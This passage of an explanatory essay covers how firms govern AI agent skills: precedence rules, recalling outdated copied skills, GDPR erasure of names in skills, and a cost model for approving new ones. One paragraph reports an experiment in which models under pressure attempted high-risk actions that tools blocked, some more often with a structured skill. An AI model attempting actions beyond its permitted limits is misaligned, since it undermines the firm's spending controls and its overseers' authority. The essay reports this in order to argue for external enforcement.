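Neither position works for every line. The firm should prevail on spending, permissions and confidential data, and the user on taste, such as the length of an email. This is close to the bounded personalisation that Gârbacea proposes. A public library reaches the most people but has the least authority over any of them, so both the firm's and the user's skills should override its skills. The firm's skill should name who can grant exceptions, since the head of sales may have a legitimate reason to spend €800 on dinner.

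Writing the order of precedence into a skill helps, but doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. Liu recommends that skills have separate fields for permissions, points where a human must approve, and cases the agent should hand to somebody else. Rewriting eight public skills in this form cut the rate of critical errors from 8.3% to 1.3%, as judged by two language models. However, in another of Liu's experiments, ordinary prose with similar information scored almost as well, so much of the benefit may come from writing the rules down, whatever the format.

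Liu also gave eight models simulated tools and pressed them to take high-risk actions, which the tools always blocked. The models attempted 42 such actions without a skill, 4 with a short skill, 8 with a long prose skill and 6 with the structured one. Claude Opus 4.7 made more attempts with the structured skill (4) than with none (2). A firm that wants to enforce its €500 limit should therefore have the payment system refuse larger claims, whatever the agent's skills contain.

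### When the author leaves

Employees' skills can hold knowledge that their firm has recorded nowhere else. On Claude, a skill that an employee has published to the organisation's library stays there after they leave, and ChatGPT's administrators can transfer a skill to a new owner. Unpublished skills are harder to recover because, according to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*, administrators can see the names of personal skills and whether the author has shared them, but not the files. This protects employees' privacy, but a firm may discover only after its accountant has left that the procedure for closing the year's accounts was in a private skill.

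OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that an organisation's data is "entirely owned by you". This settles ownership between OpenAI and its customer, but ownership between the customer and its employee depends on the employment contract and local law. A reasonable division would let the accountant take the line about brief emails to a new job, while the firm keeps the €500 limit and the name of its approver. That is easy if the lines are already in separate libraries, but likely to cause arguments if they are all in one file.

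A published skill also needs somebody to maintain it. When Maria Keller changes jobs, the line about her will be wrong, and the agent will keep sending her claims until somebody corrects the line.

### How to recall a bad skill

On Claude, removing a skill from the organisation's library takes effect immediately for everyone who uses it. Removal also permanently deletes every version, including evidence that an investigator might need, so an owner should save a copy first. Tightening the rules for new submissions does not affect skills already in the library.

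Removing a skill centrally works only if people load it from the centre, and many use copies. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, traced 2,462 software-engineering skills in public projects back to originals in skills.sh, a public registry. About three quarters were nearly exact copies when they entered the project, and 53% never changed afterwards. Of these unchanged copies, 40% had missed at least one later update to the original. Where both the copy and the original had changed, 62% of the copies had diverged from the original. In total, about 950 of the 1,210 copies whose originals had changed, or 79%, had not taken in the update.

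A missed update isn't always harmful, and some projects had good reasons to differ. One had replaced a software component in the instructions with the one it used. But if an update removed a dangerous command, most copies would still contain it. Gao and colleagues also found that people who adapted a skill often deleted its licence and author, which makes the copy harder to trace. They rarely changed the instructions on when to consult the user (only 1.6% of the adapted skills in a sample), so a poor rule about asking permission could spread through many projects without anybody reconsidering it.

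These were open-source projects, and the method would have missed renamed copies. Recalling a skill should be easier inside a firm, where everyone loads the same file. But automatic updates deliver a bad change as quickly as a correction. An operator can keep agents on one approved version (version pinning), which keeps out bad changes but also delays repairs. The safest arrangement is probably to pin versions and let an emergency withdrawal override the pin.

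Withdrawing the skill doesn't undo the decisions agents have already made with it. If the €500 line was a mistake, finance would also have to find the claims that agents had wrongly rejected. It can do this only if the agents' logs record which version of the skill they used for each claim.

### Erasing a person's data from a lesson

The line "Send claims to Maria Keller" contains Keller's personal data, although it came from somebody else's sessions. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to have such data erased without undue delay in certain cases, such as when the firm no longer needs it. The right has exceptions, including for data that the firm must keep by law. Article 19 requires the firm to tell anyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. After Keller leaves,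 the firm would probably have to remove her name from the team's skill if she asked, and tell any outside recipients of a copy.

A lesson that relates to no identifiable person falls outside the GDPR, so the firm could delete the accountant's sessions and still keep the line about checking files. The case is harder when an evolver has merged several people's sessions into one instruction, because a detail from one of them may still identify somebody. Without a record of which sessions each skill came from, the firm may not know which skills to check.

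Removing a person's data from model weights is harder still, because nobody can search the weights for a name. The European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that authorities should judge case by case whether a trained model is anonymous. Retraining without the person's data would remove its influence, but the operator would also have to redo all the later training built on that version. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* says that people's rights over training data are limited and that acting on their requests can be complex. Anthropic treats a business customer as the controller, the party legally responsible for the data, so an employee would normally have to make such a request to their employer.

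Separating a person's feedback from their account protects privacy, but it may also leave the provider unable to find that feedback again to erase it. Google keeps human-reviewed consumer chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, because the chats are no longer connected to the account. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, if an organisation can show that it can't identify the person, the right to erasure doesn't apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

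### Is approval worth the delay?

Anthropic describes three policies for a firm. A central team can build and check every skill, which slows the spread of skills. Everyone can share freely, but then nothing stops a bad skill from spreading. Or employees can build what they like for themselves and submit it for review before it reaches the whole firm. The best choice depends on how much harm review prevents and what it costs.

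Let p be the chance that a proposed lesson is bad, q the chance that the reviewer catches it, and H the harm it would do if released. Let V be the daily value of a good lesson, d the delay in days, and c the cost of the reviewer's time. Review is worthwhile when

p × q × H > (1 − p) × d × V + c

Suppose 5% of lessons are bad, the reviewer catches 60% of them, a good lesson is worth €40 a day, approval takes five days, and the reviewer's time costs €30 per lesson. Review then costs an average of €220 per lesson, including the value lost while good lessons await approval, and is worthwhile only if a bad lesson would do more than about €7,300 of harm. If approval takes one day, the threshold falls to about €2,300.

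If the reviewer clicks "Approve" almost automatically, the review costs only €2 of their time but catches just 10% of bad lessons. If the queue still takes five days, the threshold rises to €38,400. The firm still has the delay but gets little protection. The workload makes this habit easy to fall into. If 200 employees' agents each propose one lesson a week, spending ten minutes on each would take 33 hours, almost a full-time job. At 30 seconds each, the reviewer would finish in under two hours.

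Asking people to approve fewer things would help more than asking them to pay closer attention. The line about checking files is easy to test and reverse, so the firm could share it internally without approval once it passes the test. The €500 limit should wait for the head of finance's approval. An employee whose agent wrongly rejects a claim may pay the bill without complaining, so the mistake could last for months, and H grows until someone notices.

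Review usually becomes more worthwhile as the audience grows, because p rises: a lesson learned in one team is more likely to be wrong for somebody outside it. Audience size alone doesn't make review more worthwhile, since the harm of a bad lesson and the value of a good one both grow with the number of recipients. The formula also overstates the harm of delay if the author can use the lesson in the meantime. The accountant's agent can go on checking files while the public library's maintainer decides whether other users' agents should do the same.
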